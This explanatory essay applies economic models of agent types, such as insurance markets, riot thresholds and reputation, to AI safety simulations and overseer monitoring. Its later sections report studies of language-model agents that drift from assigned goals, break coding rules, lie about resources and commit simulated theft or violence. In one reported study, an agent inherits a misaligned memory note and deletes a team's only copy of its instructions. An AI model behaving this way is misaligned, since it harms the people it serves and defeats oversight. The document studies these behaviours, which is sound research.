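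This equilibrium exists only if there are enough high-risk customers. If high-risk customers are few, low-risk customers would rather subsidise them through a shared contract than accept partial cover. An insurer could then profit by offering one, but a rival could undercut it too, so the market has no equilibrium.

The separate contracts also fail when types vary continuously. Riley's *Informational Equilibrium* (1979) proved that a related class of markets has no Nash equilibrium when quality varies continuously. Hendren's *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (2014) applied Riley's argument to insurance and combined it with Akerlof's. If customers' risks fill any interval, however short, or extend to 100%, then either nobody buys insurance or no equilibrium exists. Such a population can be arbitrarily close to one with two types, so Hendren calls the partial-cover equilibrium "a knife-edge result".

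*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) gives a condition under which nobody buys insurance. The condition compares what a customer would pay for a small amount of cover with what that cover costs the insurer if everyone at equal or higher risk buys it too. Suppose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an extra unit of money is worth twice as much to a customer after an accident as without one. A customer with risk *p* would pay up to 2*p*/(1 − *p*) units if there is no accident in return for one unit if there is. Customers at that risk or above have an average risk of (1 + *p*)/2, so the insurer has to charge (1 + *p*)/(1 − *p*) units to break even.

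| Customer's risk | Most the customer would give up | Least the insurer can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 18 | 19 |
| 99% | 198 | 199 |

The customer's offer is always exactly one unit too low, so no insurance is sold. If we round the population to two types, with risks of 25% and 75%, the model wrongly predicts that insurance is sold. A high-risk customer would give up 6 units, and the insurer needs only 3, because nobody in the market has a higher risk. High-risk customers therefore buy full cover, and low-risk customers buy partial cover, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's equilibrium. Adding more types doesn't remove this mistake, because all members of the riskiest type have the same risk and can always buy cover at a price that matches it.

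Hendren points out that earlier theorists generally assumed either two types or risks capped somewhere below 100%, and concluded that some trade always occurs. In practice, insurers turn many people away. Between 12% and 23% of 65-year-olds in the United States have health conditions that would prevent them from buying long-term care insurance.

To find out why, Hendren compared people's own estimates of their risks with what later happened to them. People insurers would reject knew things about their risk that their medical records didn't show. For a market to exist, they would have to be willing to pay an estimated markup of 82% for long-term care, 66% for disability insurance and 42% for life insurance. For people insurers accept, the estimated markups were not statistically different from zero.

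These estimates depend on how Hendren modelled errors in people's answers, but they suggest that variation within a type has large effects in real markets. An insurer may put everyone who has had a stroke in one category. These people differ in ways that they know about and the insurer doesn't, such as whether their children will look after them. Raising the price for the whole category would drive out those who expect to need the least care.

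Later economists have questioned how far the missing equilibrium applies to real markets. Riley proposed a different kind of equilibrium, in which firms consider how their rivals would react, and showed that exactly one exists. Farinha Luz (2017), in *Characterization and uniqueness of equilibrium in competitive insurance*, found that a version of Rothschild and Stiglitz's model always has exactly one symmetric equilibrium if insurers can randomise their offers. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) noted that customers in the original model differ in only one respect, although real customers differ in several, and developed another competitive model.

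These changes don't affect Hendren's condition for no trade. It covers every set of contracts that customers would accept and that doesn't lose money overall, so it holds under monopoly as well as competition. But it depends on the riskiest customers. If nobody's risk is above 90%, some trade is always possible, so a few people at the top of the range can determine whether the rest can buy insurance.

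### A hundred rioters or one

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot in a square, where a single person determines the outcome. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Thresholds don't change during the riot, so a person who joins has not changed type.

Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins.

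This replacement raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51. Lowering the last person's threshold from 99 to 98 would bring the average back to 49.50, and there would still be only one rioter.

Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI agents. If one population goes wrong and another behaves well, they can't conclude that most of the agents in the first were worse.

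If a share *r* of people is rioting now, the share rioting in the next round will be *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is at most *r*. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter used this rule to study crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just past that point.

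Chance can have an equally large effect. If each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from the same city, where thresholds are evenly spread, about half of all crowds produce no rioters or only one, because the sample has nobody with a threshold of 0 or nobody with a threshold of 1.

Granovetter adapted the idea of thresholds from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation and saw it as a way to avoid "crude dichotomies" such as radical and conservative. An earlier model of a riot had divided the crowd into militants and moderates, but Granovetter doubted that two categories could describe the variation in a real crowd. Grouping people can remove differences that affect the outcome. If a modeller sorts the 100 people into 50 pairs and gives both members of each pair their average threshold, the lowest threshold becomes 0.5, so nobody is willing to go first and the riot never starts.

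The effect of replacing one person depends on everyone following their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let agents make mistakes, so that some join too early and others join late or drop out. Agents made mistakes about 3% of the time on average. The simulations used 100 random groups of 100 agents, with thresholds at Granovetter's critical point. Without mistakes, participation spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and failed in the rest. With mistakes, it spread to everyone in every group within about 25 rounds, because agents that joined by accident filled the gaps between thresholds.

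A little randomness therefore made the outcome more predictable, but it doesn't make it safe to model all the agents as a single type. If all 100 agents had a threshold of exactly 25 and made mistakes according to the same formula, fewer than one agent on average would be active at a time. Participation would almost never spread, even though the average threshold is the same as in the groups where everyone joined.

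Mistakes also helped much less in small groups. With ten agents, outcomes remained nearly as unpredictable as before. In a simulation like SWARM, which has small populations of scripted agents, one agent with an unusual threshold could therefore still decide the result.

### When is a single type good enough?

Treating varied agents as a single type is a safe simplification if the outcome is close to a linear function of the trait that varies. Suppose an agent with trait *x* contributes *f*(*x*) to the outcome. A model with identical agents calculates *f* at the average *x*, but the correct figure is the average of *f*(*x*). The two are equal if *f* is a straight line. If *f* is a gentle curve, they differ by about half its second derivative times the variance of *x*, so the difference is small when the agents are similar. If *f* has a step, the difference can be as large as the step.

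For the ten careless agents in the population of 100, who each slip in 10% of tasks, the total number of violations is linear in each agent's slip rate. If five of them never slipped and the other five slipped in 20% of tasks, the total would still be one violation per round, and a tool that halved slips would still halve it. A single careless type is therefore enough to predict the number of violations.

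The same type is not good enough for testing a rule that suspends any agent with five or more slips in 20 tasks. If all ten agents slip at the average rate, the rule suspends 4% of them. If half never slip and half slip at twice the average rate, it suspends 19%. The average slip rate is the same in both cases, but the results differ because the rule has a threshold.

Many safety rules use a limit, including SWARM's circuit breaker. In the strict scenario, its limit is a toxicity of 0.35, well above the 0.19 of a typical honest interaction. If honest agents' average toxicity ranged evenly from 0 to 0.38, the overall average would still be 0.19, but about 8% of honest agents would be above the limit because they are less capable. A model with one honest type would not include them.

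The number of types a model needs also depends on the question it is used to answer. The table below shows the evenly spread populations from all three examples rounded to different numbers of types.

| Number of types | Violators at 10% audits | Audit rate that stops everyone | Sellers that trade | Rioters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 15% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5% | 50% | 0 |
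| 10 | 10 | 19% | 20% | 0 |
| No rounding | 10 | 20% | 0% | 100 |

Two types are enough to count the violators at a 10% audit rate. The audit rate needed to stop everyone depends on the boldest opportunist, whose gain is always rounded down, so even with ten types the estimate is slightly too low. The market and the riot are harder to approximate because agents affect one another. When one seller leaves the market or one person joins the riot, others have a new reason to do the same, so a small error in the distribution can grow into a large error in the outcome.

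Rounding makes all three populations look safer than they are because it replaces extreme agents with more moderate ones. This tends to hide dangers that start with an extreme agent, such as the boldest opportunist or the first rioter. But rounding can also exaggerate a problem. With 5% audits, a model with a single type predicts 20 violators when there are really 15.

### Types as an approximation

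Economists who estimate models from data often use types without believing that people come in only a few kinds. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2021), in *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, worked out when this is justified. They assume that people vary continuously and use types to reduce the number of quantities to be estimated.

Their method first uses a computer to sort people into *K* groups with similar records, such as similar average wages and time in work. The researcher then estimates the model with one set of values for each group. The part of the error that comes from treating members of a group as identical shrinks at least as fast as *K*^(−2/*d*), where *d* is the number of traits in which people differ.

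With one trait, the error shrinks quickly as groups are added. If the trait ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the average squared difference between a person's true value and the group average is 1/(12*K*²) for *K* groups, so doubling the number of groups cuts it to a quarter. The error shrinks more slowly with more traits. If it is proportional to *K*^(−2/*d*) for *d* traits, reducing it to 1% of its value for a single group takes 10 groups with one trait, 100 with two and 10,000 with four. A follow-up, *Inference after discretizing time-varying unobserved heterogeneity* (2024), also requires the number of groups to grow at a rate that depends on the number of dimensions. A modeller whose agents differ in greed, skill, caution and willingness to copy others would do better to give each agent its own values than to write 10,000 types.

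When a researcher has only a few observations of each person, group averages can be more accurate than individual estimates, which are noisy. Bonhomme and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers over 5 to 50 periods and found less bias with groups than with a separate value for each worker. The grouped method had the additional advantage of using wages and employment together to work out which workers were alike. Types could likewise be more accurate in a safety simulation if researchers have seen each AI agent perform only a few tasks.

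The method requires records that distinguish agents who differ in relevant ways. If the records only counted violations at a 10% audit rate, for example, the method would put the original opportunists and careless agents in the same group. Adding records from a period with a 30% audit rate would separate them.

To choose the number of groups, Bonhomme and colleagues also suggest adding more until the spread within groups is no larger than the random noise in people's records, since finer distinctions would mostly reflect chance. Suppose researchers give each seller in the service market 100 test tasks and record its success rate. The noise in these rates has an average variance of 1/600. The variance within groups is slightly larger than this with seven groups and smaller with eight, so the rule selects eight.

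Eight groups describe the sellers about as well as 100 tests can. But a simulation with eight types would show a quarter of the sellers trading when the market actually collapses. Bonhomme and colleagues' guarantee covers estimates of quantities that vary smoothly with people's traits, such as how much having a job this year affects the chance of working next year. It does not cover an outcome that depends on small differences between members of the same group.

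## What changes when agents change type over time?

An overseer that trusts an agent because of its clean record assumes that the agent's type hasn't changed. Suppose the overseer checks every agent once per period. Honest agents make up 80% of the population and always pass. Opportunists make up the other 20% and pass 90% of the time. One agent has passed fifty checks in a row, and the overseer wants to know the chance that it is an opportunist.

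If types are permanent, the chance is 0.13%. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to the odds, which start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. An opportunist passes 0.9 times as often as an honest agent, so each clean check multiplies the odds by 0.9:

odds after 50 clean checks = 0.25 × 0.9^50 ≈ 0.0013

Now suppose that each honest agent has a 2% chance of turning opportunistic at the end of every period, and that opportunists never turn back. If *q* is the chance that an agent is an opportunist before a check, the overseer updates it in two steps:

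1. The agent passes, which lowers the chance to *q*′ = 0.9*q* / (1 − 0.1*q*).
2. The agent may then switch, which raises the chance to *q*′ + 0.02 × (1 − *q*′).

A clean check lowers the chance from 20% to 18.4%. Switching then adds 2% of the remaining 81.6%, or 1.6 percentage points, which brings it back to exactly 20%. The same happens in every later period, so the chance is still 20% after 50 or 500 clean checks.

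To find every such fixed point, set the result of step 2 equal to *q*. The equation simplifies to (*q* − 1)(0.1*q* − 0.02) = 0. One solution is *q* = 1, since an agent that is certainly an opportunist remains one. The other is:

*q* = switching rate ÷ opportunists' failure rate = 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 20%

A clean record moves the chance towards 20% from any starting point below 100%. If the population starts out very trustworthy, the overseer should therefore become more suspicious as clean checks accumulate.

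| Clean checks in a row | Permanent types, starting at 20% | Switching, starting at 20% | Switching, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 20% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 20% | 17.1% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 20% | 19.8% |

After 50 periods, 71% of the original population are opportunists, so an agent with a clean record is still much safer than the average veteran, though no safer than a newcomer. Lowering the risk further takes a better check rather than a longer record. If opportunists failed the check 40% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that an agent with a clean record is an opportunist would settle at 5%. If they failed less often than honest agents turned, that chance would climb towards 100%.

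### Why reputations fade when types are permanent

The agents in this example follow scripts. Agents that know they are being judged may behave differently when types can change, and sometimes they behave better.

As noted earlier, a firm whose type is permanent eventually loses its reputation for high effort if customers see only noisy signs of that effort. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved this for firms that would gain by slacking once customers trust them. Mailath and Samuelson set out the proof, which works by contradiction:

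1. Suppose customers never become sure that an ordinary firm is ordinary.
2. Customers must then come to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary firm as from a committed one, because otherwise the outcomes they see would eventually tell the two apart.
3. Since they expect high effort either way, they buy the customised product whatever the latest outcome was.
4. The firm eventually works out that they are doing this.
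5. It then gains by slacking, because a bad outcome won't change what customers buy for a long time. Customers can work this out too, which contradicts step 2.

The noise is essential because, if customers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, and fear of exposure could keep it working hard indefinitely.

In one version of the product game, a patient firm can earn more than 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if customers know it is ordinary. Yet the firm will almost certainly end up slacking in every period, with customers buying the standard product. Its average payoff is still high because distant periods get little weight. Mailath and Samuelson argue that the long run still matters to an analyst who doesn't know how old a relationship is, or to a planner who cares about later customers. An AI overseer is more like the planner, since harm in period 10,000 is as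 bad as harm in period 1.

### How replacement restores them

*Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) extends this kind of model with a small chance, in every period, that a new firm with a newly drawn type takes over. Customers can't see the change.

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% per period and 1% of new firms are committed to high effort. Then, whatever has happened before, the chance that the current firm is committed is at least 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Switching stops trust from falling to zero in the same way that it stopped suspicion from falling below 20% in the monitoring example.

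One in 10,000 is enough. If customers can see past effort, the doubling argument from the product example still applies, except that the possibility of a takeover now reduces their estimate that the firm is committed by at most 1% per period. A firm that works hard for *T* periods therefore faces doubtful customers in at most this many:

(log 10,000 + *T* × log(1/0.99)) ÷ log 2 ≈ 13.3 + 0.0145*T*

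Over 1,000 periods, that is at most 27. The limit applies after any history, so a firm that has ruined its reputation can always rebuild it. Ekmekci and co-authors proved a similar guarantee for noisy monitoring. Their guarantee requires takeovers to be rare, but not so rare that a firm with a given level of patience would give up on rebuilding.

Reputations can also rise and fall in cycles. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Phelan in which customers see effort and an ordinary firm randomises between high and low effort. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a takeover each period and half of new firms are committed to high effort. After a single lapse into low effort, customers put the chance that the firm is committed at 1%. Successive periods of high effort then raise their estimate to 3%, 7%, 14%, 29% and 58%, with an even chance of another lapse at each step until the estimate passes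 50%. An ordinary firm then stops making high effort and uses up the reputation it has built.

In a third model, by Mailath and Samuelson themselves, an ordinary, competent firm has no committed type to imitate and instead wants to show that it isn't an inept firm, which never makes an effort. If good outcomes follow high effort 80% of the time and low effort 20% of the time, a bad outcome lowers customers' estimate that the firm is competent from 90% to 69%, but from 99.9% only to 99.6%. Without takeovers, customers can become so confident that one more outcome hardly matters, and the firm loses its reason to work. The possibility that an inept firm has taken over keeps them from becoming that confident, so a competent firm can have a reason to work hard in every period if its cost of effort is low enough.

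A simulation with permanent types can go wrong in two ways. Its overseer may become too sure of the types of agents with long records, and its strategic agents may stop caring about their records sooner than they would if the overseer stayed unsure.

### Four kinds of change

A constant 2% switching rate is only one way a population can change. In this case, agents switch independently and without warning, so the overseer needs to keep running sensitive checks indefinitely.

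Suppose instead that agents change gradually. All of them start out honest, and each one's chance of failing a check grows by 0.1 percentage points per period. By period 50, every agent fails 5% of the time, but 27% of them still have clean records through luck. The overseer would learn nothing from comparing the agents' records, because all the agents are equally unreliable. It could detect the drift by plotting the whole population's failure rate over time.

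The environment can also cause the change, for example when a deadline or a persuasive message gives honest agents a reason to break a rule. Many agents may then turn at once. If there is a 2% chance per period that all 80 honest agents turn together, the average rate is the same as before, but when they do turn, failures rise from about 2 per round to about 10, instead of to 2.16. The overseer would notice much sooner and have many more failures to handle. It might also be able to reverse the change by removing the cause.

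Types can also respond to incentives. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's investment determines how likely its next quality draw is to be good. If customers learn only from breakthroughs, a firm with a poor reputation has a reason to keep investing. If they learn only from breakdowns, a single breakdown can trap the firm in a poor reputation, because customers expect it to stop investing and so it does. An overseer that hears about AI agents mainly through incident reports is closer to the second case.

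Under selection, the population's mix of types shifts because developers copy the agents that earn more, but each agent keeps its type. If the odds of drawing an opportunist grow by 5% per period, opportunists go from 20% of the population to 74% in 50 periods. A clean record is then as good evidence about an individual agent as it is with permanent types, but checks on today's population are a poor guide to the next one. Correcting individual agents would help only briefly unless the developers also changed what they reward.

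### Types that emerge from a continuous trait

Selection can even produce types in a population that starts with none. *The Evolutionary Origin of Cooperators and Defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) models pairs of individuals who can each invest any amount in a benefit that both share. Offspring inherit their parent's level of investment with small mutations, and individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Under some conditions, the population first converges on a moderate investment and then splits into cooperators who invest a lot and defectors who invest almost nothing.

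For example, suppose an individual who invests *x* and meets a partner who invests *y* earns:

payoff = 6(*x* + *y*) − 1.4(*x* + *y*)² − (4.56*x* − 1.6*x*²)

When everyone invests the same amount, an individual who invests slightly closer to 0.6 does better, so the population moves to 0.6. But once it is there, an individual who invests 0.6 + *d* earns 0.2*d*² more than everyone else, whether *d* is positive or negative, so the population splits in both directions. If nobody can invest more than 1, about 59% end up investing 1 and 41% investing nothing.

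Changing the 1.6 to 1 prevents the split. The population then settles at 0.4 and everyone stays moderate, because an individual who departs from 0.4 by *d* earns 0.4*d*² less than the others.

A model with two fixed types would describe the first population badly before the split and well after it, and would never describe the second population. The payoffs determine which case applies, so a rule that changes the payoffs can create or remove types. A modeller who writes cooperators and defectors into the program can't observe either effect.

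### Projected and measured drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows, using assumed behaviour for several language models. Detectable drift in the simulated agents began after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. The "observation windows" of up to 18 months mentioned in the limitations section were also simulated time. The median is therefore a projection, and a modeller who used it to set a drift rate would be building one simulation's assumptions into another.

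In Rath's simulation, drift also accelerates. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far real models diverged from their intended behaviour over many turns of conversation. The divergence levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level. The two papers define drift differently, so neither refutes the other, but only the levelling off was measured in real models.

Some of the most direct measurements test whether an agent keeps its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and emails that encouraged the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget spent on stocks suited to the assigned goal fell below the share in a run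 without this pressure. With a plainly worded goal, scores over 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced drift significantly for every model.

All four models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 and an even more explicit prompt. The newer models showed no drift in 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

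This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a switching rate high enough to matter. Ten runs of 30 steps make 300 steps per model. A model with a 1% chance of switching at each step would go all 300 without switching about 5% of the time. If the overseer's checks caught opportunists 10% of the time, a 1% switching rate would still keep the overseer's suspicion at 10%.

Random switching is probably the wrong way to model changes in type, because the newer language models did drift when their history contained a pattern to follow. Menon and colleagues had them take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the takeover tests in the trading simulation. In another test, the researchers changed the goal partway through, and the standard versions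 of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. This also counts as drift, although here the agents changed too little.

Drift also depends on which value the pressure favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. When told to favour efficiency over security, GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. There was little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. Because GPT-5 mini broke its instructions in favour of security, it was closer to a principled rule-breaker than to an opportunist.

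One result from the same experiment looks more like fixed types. Grok Code Fast 1 broke the same efficiency rule at every step in one of its ten runs and never broke it in the other nine. An average over the ten runs would show a steady violation rate of 10%, although no single run had that rate.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions, and found that drift was also concentrated in particular tasks. Each model attempted every task four times. Tasks that led to drift at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts on average. If every attempt had the same 30% chance of drift, that figure would be 39%. A modeller could represent this better by making drift depend on the task than by giving each agent a switching rate.

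Drift can also be reversed. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations lost their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, and that a single corrective exchange restored it. The benchmark measures tone and style more than goals, and its main results rest on one representative session. Still, the monitoring example can easily include a return rate. If 8% of opportunists turned honest again in each period, the fixed point would fall from 20% to 11%.

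Researchers sometimes use "drift" for behavior that isn't a change over time. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) use "safety drift" for agents that refuse a request in words and then start to carry it out. Their score compares words with actions over a whole episode, and they note that it doesn't directly measure drift over time.

### Change through experience and memory

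An agent can also change because of what it remembers, even if nobody retrains the underlying model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent summarise lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, none of which was an attack. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the lessons in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

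Han, Xiong and colleagues found a milder effect from rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), they trained a small model to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. A version that had not been trained to use the tool also came to use it less, but lost only about 5 points of accuracy. In both experiments the agent's own history caused the change, so two copies of one model could become different types by doing different work.

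A longer context can degrade behaviour whatever it contains, so it's hard to tell whether the memories themselves cause the harm. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, and counts only the extra degradation from the biased ones. Every model tested still drifted. Change through memory isn't always harmful, though. In *MicroVerse*, Deng, Tan and colleagues (2026) let simulated characters revise their own moral boundaries, and the most common addition, at 24%, was a commitment against self-deception.

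Memory can also carry misalignment from one agent to another. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested this with 11 models in 20 scenarios. In the first session, a prompt made an agent misaligned, but the agent lacked the tool or permission to act on its goal. In the second session, an agent with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task inherited the first agent's memory and could take the harmful action. In one scenario, the first agent left a note that a folder should be removed, and the second deleted a team's only copy of its operating instructions.

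When the first prompt stated the misaligned goal, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only values and the agent had to work out a goal from them, the figure was 18%. In control runs without a misaligned prompt, it was zero. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that worked, so these rates show that this can happen but don't estimate how often it would happen in normal use.

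The inherited goals could last. Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents in ten combinations of model and scenario. In five of the eight combinations where the memory grew substantially, the second agent still acted on the note at close to the maximum rate after 100 sessions. The other three involved the most harmful scenarios. In two of them, agents in the intervening sessions recognised the instruction as suspicious, and in the third, the instruction's effect weakened as other notes accumulated.

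Replacing the agent doesn't necessarily help, because the goal is stored in the memory rather than the model. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when its own earlier session had written the note, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. In a comparable set of runs, removing the memory tool reduced success from 71% to 11%. Some runs still succeeded because agents saved their goals in ordinary files instead.

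In the monitoring example, the second agent would count as honest. It would pass every check until it had both the note and the opportunity, and then it would act like a different type. A simulation could represent this by attaching the disposition to the shared memory instead of to the agent, so every agent that reads the memory is at risk of changing type.

### New models under old names

Hidden takeovers like those in reputation theory also happen to real language models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that companies update their models without changing the names. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

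Kaplan's experiment shows how gradual drift can look like a sudden switch. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, until the harmful share reached 90%, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, the same model got steadily worse as the share rose. An overseer that checked only the reasoning mode could conclude that the agent had two types, when its disposition had been changing gradually. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in deployed systems.

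How long a model can be treated as one type depends on how much it changes over time compared with how much it differs from other models. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to score the same items every day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For Gemini and several Claude configurations, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any one day, those models differed from others by 0.67 to 0.88 points. They were still distinguishable after 25 days, but the differences over time were more than half as large as those between models. Some of the difference over time was ordinary variation between runs, and some may reflect news that the chatbots found online. For Mistral, whose underlying system changed during the study, the difference over time reached 1.0 points, which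 is larger than the same-day differences between those other models and the rest.

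## Do AI agents behave like members of stable types?

Gemini and Claude chatbots remained distinguishable over 25 days, but they were scoring the same items every day. A modeller who gives an agent a permanent type also assumes that the agent will keep behaving like that type on new tasks and among new neighbours.

Three findings would support the assumption that agents belong to stable types. The first is that agents behave consistently across situations, so one that cuts corners in one job also cuts them in another. The second is that their violation rates form clusters with gaps between them instead of a smooth spread. The third is that agents behave the same way in new company, so one that breaks rules among rule-breakers keeps breaking them among honest agents.

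### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran ten language-model agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent has a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and it needs credits to recharge. Agents can propose laws and vote on them. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but agents can still commit all three, and their instructions mention that they can gain influence by punching others.

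Five simulated towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. In each of four towns, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had three Grok, three Gemini, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents, and three of the ten survived.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
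| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The models differed greatly from one another, and three of the four had similar violation rates in their own town and in the mixed town. Both findings support the idea of stable types. Grok was the exception. Its agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, but would have committed about 105 at the rate from their own town.

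Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of less violent neighbours, but other explanations are possible. Everyone in the Grok town was dead within four days, so the 4.6% covers only the opening days of a run. The three Grok agents in the mixed town also held only three of the ten roles and may have had fewer attacks to retaliate against. Whatever the cause, a modeller who measured the violation rate in the Grok-only town and scripted Grok agents to match it would have overestimated their violations in the mixed town about tenfold.

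The researchers also argue that violations depend on the model, not the role. The risk researcher had a violation rate of 3.6% when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude. But the Grok figure comes from the all-Grok town and the Claude figure from the mixed one, so the risk researcher was surrounded by different agents as well as running on a different model.

Agents on the same model could differ widely. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, and the first two committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. The third had a lower rate than a Grok agent and a GPT-5-mini agent. Different roles may explain part of the differences among the Gemini agents. The rates of all ten agents, in descending order, were 7.8%, 3.1%, 2.0%, 1.4%, 0.6%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.07%, 0% and 0%. These rates don't fall into obvious clusters, but ten agents are too few to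 settle whether types exist.

Claude agents were not consistent across kinds of misconduct. In their own town they committed no thefts, assaults or arson, but that town had more confirmed deception than any other. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, saying it had none left, when the town's ledger showed that it did. The two Claude agents in the mixed town produced no such cases, although about four would be expected at the same rate.

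The numbers come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report the same general pattern each time, but the figures varied. Agents in one town also affect one another, so ten Grok agents fighting among themselves provide much less evidence about Grok than ten separate trials would.

### Agents that follow the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measures more precisely how other agents influence an agent's choices. In its experiments, a group of agents, usually 50, chose between two opposing views, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent, picked at random, saw what all the others supported and chose which view to support. The experiments covered nine language models and 100 pairs of views.

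Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first view minus the share that support the second, so that *m* is 0 in a balanced group and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picks the first view followed the same S-shaped curve:

*P*(*m*) = (tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)] + 1) / 2

Here *h* is the agent's own leaning towards the first view, and *b* measures how strongly the agent responds to that leaning and to the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

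Suppose *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a slight leaning. The agent's choice then depends mainly on its company:

| Group | *m* | Chance of picking the favoured view |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 60% |
| Stable majority in favour | 0.97 | 98.7% |
| Stable majority against | −0.93 | 3.5% |

The opposing majority is stable because the agents' choices maintain it. If 3.5% of agents support the favoured view and 96.5% oppose it, *m* is −0.93, and at that value each agent picks the favoured view 3.5% of the time, which keeps the split the same. The same agent would appear mildly in favour if questioned in a balanced group and firmly against if questioned inside the opposing majority.

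A stable opposing majority is possible only if *b* is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*b*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*b*)) / *b*

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *b* = 2 the limit is 0.27. An agent with *h* = 0.3 picks its favoured view 77% of the time in a balanced group, and a group of such agents always eventually returns to that view.

More than 60% of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers checked the formula by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side the agents didn't favour. Groups within the limit tended to stay on that side, while the others returned to the side they favoured. Larger models generally followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family.

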